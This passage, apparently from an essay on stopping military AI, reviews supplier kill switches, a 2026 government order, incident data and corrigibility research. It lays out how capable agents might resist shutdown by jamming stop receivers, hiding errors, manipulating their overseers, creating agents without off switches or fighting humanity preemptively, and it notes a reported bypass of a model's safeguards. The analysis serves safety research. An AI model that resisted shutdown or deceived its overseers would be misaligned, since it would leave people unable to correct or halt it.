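The two sides disagreed about whether a company could refuse some uses of Claude, but neither questioned the Pentagon's right to stop using it. The case is therefore good evidence that authority over military AI is contested. It is weaker evidence that such disputes cause missed stops, and the government was, if anything, worried about false stops.

### What a supplier's switch does to a force that depends on it

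Other suppliers may be able to shut off their models, which Anthropic could not do. If the harbour model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can cut off the navy's access at any time.

Letting the supplier stop a military AI system could prevent a disaster. The supplier may learn from another customer that the model mistakes fishing vessels for warships, and it can act even if a commander is too worried about defending a harbour to do so. But the supplier doesn't know what is happening at sea, and an enemy could bribe its staff, threaten them or break into its systems. One mistaken command might also stop the model for every force that uses it.

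Suppose that each year the supplier has a 1% chance of wrongly halting the boats in battle, doing the navy 1,000 units of harm, and a 5% chance of stopping a mistaken attack that would have done as much harm. On average, the switch causes 10 units of harm a year and prevents 50, so it is worth having. But if nine-tenths of the harm from a mistaken attack falls on fishing crews and only a tenth on the navy, the switch spares the navy 5 units a year and causes it 10, so the navy would rather do without it. Who holds the switch matters partly because a missed stop and a wrongful one often harm different people.

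*Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government must have the contractual and technical authority to stop any mission-critical AI system. It adds that the government should be able to freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and keep operating if the relationship with the supplier breaks down. Those extra powers would protect a force if someone else tried to stop its system. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly barred AI companies from unilaterally withdrawing a deployed model from military use.

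Both measures make a false stop by the supplier less likely. They also leave the decision with the commander and the government, who have the strongest reasons to keep fighting. If the supplier discovers a dangerous fault, it has to persuade them to act.

Depending on an AI model can also weaken the government's own ability to stop it. On the day of the president's order, the federal personnel office blocked its staff from using Claude, while the Pentagon got up to six months to phase it out. The phase-out was a planned replacement, not an emergency halt, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon would have been slow to stop a dangerous system. But a commander who needs six months to replace a model will find it much harder to switch it off during a battle.

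### An order that stopped more than it named

In June 2026 the government itself made a supplier cut off access to its models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of cybersecurity teams and infrastructure companies in a programme run with the government. According to Perez, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

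The government said someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic then trained a filter to block the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The order has not been published, so this account relies heavily on Anthropic's statements.

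The order targeted users by nationality, but the only available switch turned off whole models. As a result, American cybersecurity teams lost a tool that the order did not forbid them to use, including some teams that worked with the government that issued the order.

An allied navy would have been in a worse position, because its officers are foreign nationals. If the harbour belonged to an American ally and its boats relied on Fable 5, a dispute in Washington about safeguards could have halted them mid-battle. Zittrain's proposal for exported weapons that expire would deliberately give a supplying government that kind of power, which in June was largely a side effect. According to the evidence in the California case, a copy of a model on the Pentagon's own systems would have kept running, which gives allies a good reason to demand their own copies.

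### What has stopped harmful AI in practice

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, for evidence of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Perez developed the method on 80 incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the remaining 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it if nothing did. Perez resolved the models' disagreements by rules fixed beforehand and decided the hardest cases personally.

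AI was central in 1,213 incidents, and nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80%. An action counted as a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a robot after it had hit a child did not qualify. In the other 241 incidents, a company, a government agency, a court or a service provider usually stopped the system. An automatic cutoff inside the system did so in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a way to stop the system was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but sometimes nobody had built the technology for it. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. In other cases, the means existed but nobody had clear authority to use them or make someone else use them. American courts kept using a reoffending-prediction program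 for years after researchers had documented racial bias in it, because no institution was responsible for suspending it.

| Kind of harm | Authority was missing | Technology was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Overall, authority was missing four times as often as technology, which seems to support the fourth premise. But technology was missing more often than authority in cases of physical harm, the kind most relevant to weapons. The same was true for agents that act over several steps with little supervision, where technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in 5. These numbers suggest that a late or undeliverable order is a bigger problem for weapons than a dispute over who may give one.

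Even that conclusion is tentative, because the data contain very little about war. Of the 51 physical cases without the necessary technology, 18 involve chatbots (mostly self-harm or bad medical advice), 15 involve vehicles and 9 involve robots. Missile-defence systems appear only among the nine "other" systems, which also include navigation apps. Armies also keep many of their failures secret, so a public database can't include them.

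The classifications are uncertain too. The two models' labels matched in about 80% of incidents for what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% for what could have stopped it. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases in which the labels matched and changed five. There is no measure of agreement for the choice between missing authority and missing technology. Perez also counted deepfakes and similar content spread on online platforms as problems of authority, which accounts for a good part of the overall result. Quiet, successful stops are less likely to reach the database, so the true share of dangerous systems that someone halts is probably higher than 20%.

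### What the law requires in war

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement for some kind of stop, and only three of those provide a way to halt a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The forty cover AI in general and exclude military rules such as Directive 3000.09, so the count is weak evidence of how well armed forces regulate themselves.

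Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must provide a "stop" button or something similar, and the organisation using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it poses certain serious risks. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the button.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion, in Article 2(3), depends on a system's purpose, not its technology. A company that sells the same high-risk software to power stations and to an army must give it a stop function for the civilian market. The Act neither requires the army to use that function nor specifies which officer may use it.

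Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but by October Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI. Feldgoise and colleagues write that recent American proposals would require mechanisms for rapidly interrupting an AI system, and that some would let government officials order their use. This power would make it clearer who can order a company to stop, but it would help less with a military system, because the officials who could stop it would belong to the government that had decided to use it.

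International rules could put outside pressure on a government. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats weakened an attempt at a UN treaty on autonomous weapons in September. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross told Gault that some categories of autonomous weapon should be banned and others restricted. He worried that AI's speed was eroding human control, and warned that negotiations among many countries take a long time.

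In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva decided to develop rules on autonomous weapons, after years of talks that produced nothing binding. The talks run by consensus, so any one government can block a binding rule, and both the United States and Russia have resisted one.

Even a binding rule that someone must always be able to halt an autonomous weapon might not settle who has the authority to do so. If two allies shared the harbour boats, one might want to halt them while the other's ships were under attack. Both could comply with the rule and still disagree about whose order should take precedence.

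## Corrigibility, and why a capable system may resist shutdown

The fifth premise is that more capable systems may resist a stop. Suppose the navy's stop order reaches the harbour boats, passes every check and comes from an officer with undisputed authority. An ordinary boat halts unless something is broken. A boat controlled by a sufficiently capable AI system might work out that halting would end its mission and act to prevent a stop, perhaps before anyone has sent an order.

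Most software can't resist shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero almost certainly has no information about its own off switch and no way to interfere with it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent can model its off switch and tamper with it, the outcome also depends on the agent's goals. Thornley uses words like "want" and "prefer" as shorthand for how an agent acts, so the argument doesn't require a machine with feelings.

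### What a corrigible system would do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced that word for a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They set at least four requirements:

- The system tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
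- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

A boat that halts on command may still fail the other three requirements. It might hide its doubtful target classifications so that no officer thinks of halting it. It might fail to report a broken stop receiver, or launch a small drone without one.

The definition refers to "the programmers", but in war an enemy crew that captured a boat would also want it to accept their corrections, so the navy needs a boat that cooperates only with its principals. Thornley sets aside the problem of principals who disagree by assuming that all humans want the same things, while acknowledging that they don't.

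Thornley concentrates on the narrower shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The third condition rules out trivial designs, such as a boat that never leaves the dock. Thornley also points out that if safe agents are useless, developers may build useful ones that nobody can shut down.

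### Why staying on serves almost any goal

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown under almost any goal, because it can usually achieve more of the goal if it keeps running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot can resist shutdown without fearing death if it predicts that it will fetch no coffee once it is off and has some way of keeping itself on.

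Researchers call this the instrumental argument because staying on is a means to another goal. They call a subgoal "instrumentally convergent" if it helps with many different final goals, as money does for people.

Conitzer notes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that Russell's argument applies to "more or less any definite objective", so there are exceptions. A boat whose task is to sail home and switch itself off gains nothing by staying on afterwards, and some researchers have proposed making shutdown itself an agent's main goal.

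Soares and colleagues say the problem arises only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider ways around its shutdown button. A heat-seeking missile can't do this, however lethal it is, but a more capable agent might disable the shutdown code, physically block the button, talk its programmers out of pressing it, or build new agents without buttons.

### Counting outcomes

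In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make "almost any goal" precise by counting. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets a boat choose among three: guarding the harbour, patrolling the coast or returning to base. Nobody knows what the boat values, so each of the four outcomes is given a value drawn at random in the same way. Each is then equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on leads to nine outcomes, it is best nine times in ten.

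The answer doesn't depend on the particular values, as long as they differ. For example, the values 100, 7, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 100 in six of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues use a similar idea of "most" in their theorems. They start with any set of goals, shuffle the values among the outcomes, and show that under certain conditions at least as many shuffles favour the choice that leaves more options open as favour the other choice.

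"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do on average across them. If the values of outcomes are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down can expect 0.5, because it has only one outcome. An agent that can choose the better of two outcomes can expect about 0.67, and one that can choose among three can expect 0.75. Avoiding shutdown therefore preserves power in this sense, even for an agent that never tries to control anyone.

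This is one reason the danger could grow with intelligence, as the Future of Life Institute claims. A more capable agent can reach more outcomes if it stays on, so shutdown is less likely to be the best one. It also plans better, which brings it closer to the perfect planner in the theorem, and it has more ways to interfere with the switch. Autonomy can have a similar effect, since a boat allowed to refuel itself has more choices than one that must ask.

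This argument is weak because nobody draws a trained system's goals at random. A navy that spends months teaching its boats to halt on command is trying to give halting a high value. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that pursue their goals perfectly, and left learned behaviour to future work. A follow-up, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to such behaviour.

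The philosopher David Thorstad thinks counting goals is the wrong approach. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more criminal versions. But the longer list doesn't make the original person more likely to commit a crime.

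Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. In the boat example, splitting "off" into ten versions that differ only in which light blinks would make some version of shutdown best ten times in 13. If that result is believable, Dreamland is an easy way to prevent shutdown resistance. But if a sensible agent would treat all ten versions as nearly the same, counting outcomes is a poor guide to what the agent would do, including whether it would resist shutdown.

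Thorstad seems right about this. The theorem shows that an agent doesn't need a strange or malicious goal to have a reason to avoid shutdown. It doesn't give the probability that a particular trained system will resist, so the figures of three in four and nine in ten don't apply to real boats.

### An agent with a preference will reach for the button

Thornley's first theorem is about what a single agent will do if it prefers staying on to shutting down, or the reverse, so it doesn't require counting goals. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it.

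Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't change when other options become available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and chooses with its own next move in mind.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about the rest of what happens.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind which of them gets more of the probability.
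5. Its preferences are consistent: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

Suppose a boat calculates a 50% chance that an officer will press the shutdown button if it does nothing. Trying to prevent the press would reduce the chance to 20%, and trying to cause it would raise the chance to 90%. With invented values for being shut down and for staying on, the boat's average results are as follows.

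| Value of staying on | Value of shutting down | Leave | Prevent | Cause | What the boat does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 8.8 | 4.6 | Prevents |
| 10 | 12 | 11 | 10.4 | 11.8 | Causes |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Has no reason to interfere |

By the theorem, an agent that meets the six assumptions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, or to cause the press if it prefers to shut down. Even a slight preference is enough, because in this version the agent loses nothing by interfering.

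The case in the second row of the table is also dangerous. Soares and colleagues had proved a narrower result for an agent that gets a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button. If the reward is too small, the agent has a reason to protect itself from the button. If the reward is too large and the agent can't press the button itself, it might cause harm on purpose, such as shelling a ferry if it controls a boat, to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

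The agent is safe in the last row, where it has no preference, and some researchers have tried to design agents that stay there. Thornley's second theorem shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must then prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent about at most six of them. Each of its preferences about the other 30 or more could be a reason to interfere with the button.

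This result assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley has since explored agents that can't.

### What a patient agent will pay

An agent that interferes with its shutdown button usually has to give something up. A boat that spends an hour jamming its own stop receiver isn't guarding the harbour during that hour, and that loss might deter it. Thornley's third theorem concerns how much an agent would be willing to give up to interfere.

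Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which doesn't require much patience, and it expects someone to shut it down tomorrow morning. It can find 50 facts today and then be shut down, or it can spend today preventing the shutdown, find nothing, and find 101 facts tomorrow. As long as an extra day without facts makes no difference to it, it prefers the second plan, so it would give up a whole day's work to stay on.

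A more patient agent would give up more to avoid being shut down. If it would rather wait until tomorrow for 101 facts than take 84 today, it would give up 84 facts to avoid the shutdown. Patience also makes agents useful, because an agent that cares only about the next moment can't save fuel for next week. Thornley concludes that designers face a trade-off between how useful an agent is and how easily they can shut it down.

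Impatient agents are one possible compromise. They would be safe if interfering with shutdown always required them to give up more than they were willing to, but designers would have to guarantee that. Short missions could help in a similar way, since a boat that has to return in half an hour has little to gain from an extra ten minutes at sea.

Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result of dropping the third assumption and training the agent to dislike tampering with the button. An agent trained not to block the button might learn to avoid only that method and still mislead the officer, make a decoy button or enlist another agent. Even a general dislike of tampering might be too weak when the agent sees an unusually good opportunity. Soares and colleagues compare adding penalties for bad behaviour to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread. They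 would rather build an agent that has no reason to resist.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but disputes what it implies. Thorstad argues that, without extra premises about what agents value, the theorems give no good reason to expect agents to resist shutdown when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable permanent loss).

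An agent may have several goals, and staying on may serve one while damaging another. Thorstad illustrates this in the companion paper with bank robbery. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if it were safe, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Extinction would also ruin many goals, so anyone who predicts that an agent would risk it to stay on must argue that the agent cares very little about people, or cares far more about something else.

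Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model doesn't take instructions in a foolishly literal way, but a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

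Thorstad's second objection is that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, so it shows only what the agent would prefer without a request. Thorstad illustrates this with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when told to. The dog has a conditional preference, because it prefers to eat the thing if nobody objects and to drop it if its owner does.

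A request to stop could change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that something has gone wrong, which might make staying on look worse. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also see tampering with the button differently once someone has asked it to stop. Such an agent would violate the third assumption without any special training about buttons. Thorstad grants that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

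This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem alone proves that capable agents will disobey. It is less convincing about what an agent does before it receives a request. For example, a boat could obey every stop order but hide the errors that would lead an officer to send one, which would fail the second requirement of corrigibility.

Thorstad's third objection is that some proposed fixes make agents worse at their tasks. Thornley and others have trained simple agents to have no preference between short and long runs. Suppose such an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or two if it presses a button that delays its shutdown. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets two coins, while the trained agent chooses a length at random and averages 1.5. If the long run offered 100 coins, the trained agent would average 50.5, and its loss grows without limit as the long run's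 reward increases.

Thorstad notes that the developers of this training method know about its drawback. The drawback could still be worth accepting if resistance is likely and dangerous, so this objection depends on the other two. But a navy might refuse to buy a boat that had no preference for surviving, even if it were easier to stop than any other.

### A case that doesn't count goals

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defends the instrumental argument without assuming anything about how common different goals are. Clark considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and needs time to achieve it. People who can override the agent might stop it before it finishes, so the agent has a reason to make an override less likely.

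An agent with a kind goal may still have a reason to resist shutdown. An agent whose goal is for people to flourish has no reason to kill them, but it might manipulate the few who control the override. Suppose ten people control it in a country of ten million, and the agent's goal adds up everyone's welfare equally. Ruining those ten people's lives would reduce the total by about one millionth. If controlling them improved the agent's chance of success by more than that, the expected total would still rise.

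Clark's argument partly answers Thorstad's first objection, because its agent cares about human welfare and still interferes. But Clark assumes that the agent never treats an override as evidence of its own mistake, whereas Thorstad expects a sensible agent to do so. Clark accepts that an agent with real doubts about its goal could prefer to keep its overseers. Clark also concedes that the argument shows an incentive to interfere but not how strong it is, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

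### Orders that do the theory's work

The theory tries to derive a reason to resist shutdown from an AI system's goals, but in war commanders could supply that reason through their orders. Suppose the navy gives a capable AI agent control of the harbour boats and orders it to keep them operational, finish the mission, and distrust anything that interrupts the mission. None of these orders mentions the off switch, and each makes sense when an enemy is trying to sink the boats or deceive the agent.

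The first order gives the agent a preference for staying on, which Thornley's first theorem requires. The second might give the mission more weight than a commander's later wishes. Conitzer describes a related problem with a system whose main goal is to shut down and whose second goal is some other task. If it also has a higher-priority instruction to "always complete all objectives given", it might postpone shutdown until it has finished the task.

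The third order weakens the conditional preference that Thorstad relies on. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 if the boats have identified their targets correctly and −90 if they haven't, while halting is worth 0. With a 1% chance of a mistake, carrying on is worth 9 on average. If a genuine stop request raises that chance to 50%, carrying on is worth −40, so the agent halts, as Thorstad would expect. But suppose the agent can't tell genuine requests from forgeries, and believes that nine in ten are forged and therefore no evidence of a mistake. A request then raises the chance of a mistake only to about 6%. Carrying on is still worth about 4, so the agent ignores the request, even if it is genuine.

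These orders are hypothetical, but the third has a human precedent in the Norwegian directive of 1949, which told officers to treat any order to stop as false. Officers following it could have ignored a real order from their government without any drive for self-preservation, and an AI agent could do the same.

Resistance of this kind also requires much less than Thorstad's existential catastrophe does. An agent that cares about humanity could still resist if it judged that this particular halt was a trick, or that the harbour mattered more than the officer realised. Understanding morality might not prevent that, since a conscientious human officer could make the same mistake.

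On the other hand, a problem that comes from instructions may be easier to fix than one that comes from the nature of goals. The navy could add a fourth order to obey any stop order with a valid digital signature, even if doing so conflicts with the other three. A separate device could check signatures and cut the power, so that the agent would not have to judge whether a stop order is valid. But the agent would still have to leave the device alone, and an order to keep the boats operational gives it a reason to interfere.

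### When the off switch is what the two sides are fighting over

An AI system might also be one side in a war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers future AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. Even then, Goldstein doesn't assume there will be a war. War destroys things both sides want, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting.

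Suppose people and an AI system are each 50% likely to win a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Fighting gives each side an expected 40% of the original total (0.5 × 0.8). An equal split gives each side 50%, so both should prefer peace.

Such a bargain can fail if the balance of power is about to shift. If the AI system will soon be much stronger, it can demand a larger share later, so people have a reason to attack while they still have an even chance. The AI system may foresee this and attack first. Goldstein's examples of preventive attacks include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Sudden jumps in power are especially dangerous because they leave less time to renegotiate.

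An off switch makes the problem worse because agreeing to one shifts power to people. Suppose people offer the AI system half of everything if it accepts a switch. The switch would lower its chance of winning a war to 10% and its expected share from fighting to 8%. People could then cut its share from 50% to 10%, and it would still do better to take the 10% than to fight. If the system foresees this, it may prefer to fight at once for an expected 40%. People might sincerely intend to keep their promise, but they would have to prove it before the system accepted the switch.

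Goldstein uses the instrumental argument to explain why an AI system would have an interest in avoiding the switch, so Thorstad's objections apply here too. Goldstein's argument also doesn't apply to a group of harbour boats, which could never fight humanity on equal terms. It would become more relevant if a government short of people during a long war handed much of its work to AI systems, since that would also shift power towards them.

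Goldstein's proposals include capping improvements in AI capabilities, so that neither side has to fear a sudden shift. Two countries at war would find that hard to accept, since each would worry that the other was still improving its systems.

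## Deference through uncertainty

Clark's case for resistance assumes an agent that treats its goal as settled. Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley have proposed instead building agents that try to do what people want but start out unsure what that is. Such an agent would take an order to stop as evidence that it has misjudged. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this idea.

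In the game, a robot is considering an action and has three choices:

- It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch first.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can propose the action and wait, and a person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The robot's score is the action's value to the person if the robot acts, and zero if it is off. The robot doesn't know that value, only how likely each possible value is.

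### Why waiting pays

Suppose a harbour boat can either fire on an approaching vessel at once or wait for its commander's decision. It estimates a 60% chance that the commander would want it to fire, in which case firing is worth +10, and a 40% chance that firing would be a mistake, worth −10. Not firing is worth 0. Firing at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the boat waits and the commander always answers correctly, it fires only when it should, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. So the boat should wait, even though the commander will probably approve by its estimate.

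The same reasoning works for any set of values. Let U be what the action is worth, and let E stand for an average over everything the boat considers possible. A boat that decides alone has to choose between acting, worth E[U], and stopping, worth 0. A boat that waits gets the better of U and 0 in every case. The better of two numbers is never less than either of them, so its average can't be less than either average:

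E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better if the action could turn out to be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

The argument works only if the commander's answer depends on what the action is worth. If something switched the boat off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the boat would do better to fire at once. An agent that treats its overseers' orders as random therefore has no reason to preserve its off switch, whereas one that treats them as information behaves more like Thorstad's dog, which drops what it has found because its owner objects.

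### A commander who makes mistakes

Suppose the commander gives the wrong answer with chance e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. With a 10% error rate, waiting is worth 5, still much better than the 2 from acting at once. At 40% the two are equal, and above that the boat should stop deferring.

The threshold of 40% is also the boat's own chance of being wrong, and this is no coincidence. If the boat is right with chance p, acting at once is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better when

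e < 1 − p.

When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the boat should defer only if the commander is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the boat is 90% confident, it should defer only if the commander errs less than 10% of the time. At 99% confidence, that limit falls to 1%. Better sensors can therefore reduce deference. That might be reasonable if the boat's confidence is justified, but an overconfident boat would also defer less.

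Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. In the paper's model of human error, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. That assumption may be too optimistic for an officer with seconds to decide whether to fire. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot will do.

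Making the boat more uncertain helps only up to a point. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger reason to wait, but too much made it less useful. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests that deference will be harder to secure in a system that runs a whole patrol than in one that decides whether to fire a single gun.

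### Adding jamming and delay

The published game has no enemy in it. The wartime version that follows is this text's own extension, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the commander never makes mistakes, but an enemy blocks the answer with probability j. If the boat treats silence as an order to stop, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − j). Acting at once is worth 2, so waiting is better only if j is below two-thirds. Forged stop orders have the same effect, since a boat that receives a false "stop" loses as much as one whose approval never arrives.

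If the boat instead treats silence as permission to continue, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − j) + 2j, or 6 − 4j. This is better than acting at once unless the jamming is total, so the boat still has a reason to wait. But each stop order has probability j of not arriving. At 50% jamming, the boat is still willing to be stopped, but half of the commander's stop orders never reach it.

Stopping on silence is the safer default as long as the boat waits for the commander. If jamming reaches 70%, however, a boat that must stop on silence does better by not asking. If it can bypass the switch, it will then miss every stop the commander would have ordered. A boat that continues on silence would keep asking and miss 70% of those stops.

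Waiting also takes time, during which the vessel may escape or shoot first. If c is the loss from this delay, waiting is worthwhile only when c is less than the boat's estimate of the gain from the answer.

| Chance of jamming | Highest delay cost worth paying if silence means stop | Highest delay cost worth paying if silence means continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
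| 75% | None | 1 |

Human error lowers these limits further. At 50% jamming, they fall from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 1.5 if the commander is wrong 10% of the time. Escalation could easily tire officers into making more mistakes, lead the enemy to jam harder, and make each second matter more, all at the same time.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* reaches a similar conclusion in a setting without a war. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine works with a person whose goals it has to infer. The off-switch game is based on this framework. The article finds that the machine can stop deferring after minor changes to any of three assumptions: that the game is played once, that the person is rational and that the person's feedback is free. It adds that behaviour close to corrigibility might still protect against the worst catastrophes.

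A rival's machines can also make waiting dangerous. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether AI agents that would each defer on their own still do so when they interact. Suppose the harbour boat loses 6 if it waits and an enemy boat fires without human approval. With a clear link, the harbour boat should wait only if the chance of the enemy firing this way is below two-thirds. With 50% jamming and a rule to continue if it hears nothing, that chance must be below one-third. Two navies could each build a boat that defers in trials and find that neither defers when the boats meet.

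### When the AI has seen something the commander hasn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. A commander ashore rarely does, because the boat's cameras and radar collect far more than anyone can review. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where each side sees only part of the situation. The researchers found that an AI assistant may then do best by sometimes avoiding its off switch, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same result.

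One of their examples involves deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI assistant has obtained some code to delete the files, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

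| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A person with version 1.0 would get −1 on average by saying yes, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 would get +2 on average, so they agree. Over the four combinations, the results are 0, 0, −1 and +5, for an average of 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. People give the same answers as before, but the answers are now always right, because people can infer from being asked that the code is modern. The results are +3, 0, −1 and +5, for an average of 1.75. However, the assistant sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which a fully informed person would have stopped.

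Garber and colleagues prove that the side with more information can make the decision alone. The assistant can always wait for the person's decision without losing anything if the person has all the relevant information it has, and it never needs to wait if it has all the relevant information the person has. This is true even if neither side has all the relevant information. The boat therefore has no reason to keep the switch if its commander has no relevant information to add, but it could have one if the commander knew about, say, a ceasefire that was missing from the boat's information.

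Giving the commander a better screen can make the boat defer less. In a variant of the file example, the operating system has three versions. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits. If they see the whole number, the assistant waits for one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to about 1.33. The extra information lets the person and the assistant divide the work in a better way that involves less asking.

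Limiting the assistant to a short message can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant may face one of two rare situations or a common one. If it can't send any message, it always waits. If it can send one of two messages, it can use them to report which rare situation it is in, and act alone in the common one. With three messages it can describe everything it sees, so it can go back to always waiting. With the payoffs they print, always waiting does equally well in the two-message case, but raising one of the payoffs by half makes acting alone better. Jamming that leaves the boat able to send only a brief report might therefore be worse for deference than either a full link or none.

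These results assume that people draw the right conclusion from being asked. Some people won't, and Garber and colleagues show that giving such a person more information can make the outcome worse. An assistant might then have a reason to keep that person less informed. A boat that did this would fail another requirement of corrigibility, that it not deceive or manipulate its operators.

The assistant avoids the switch only when this improves the average result. Garber and colleagues argue that this behaviour still matters because no simple score captures everything people want, so people may reject a plan that maximises the score. Their model also assumes that the two sides share exactly the same aims. Garber and colleagues don't know how often their counterintuitive examples occur in real life.

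### An order that no longer adds anything

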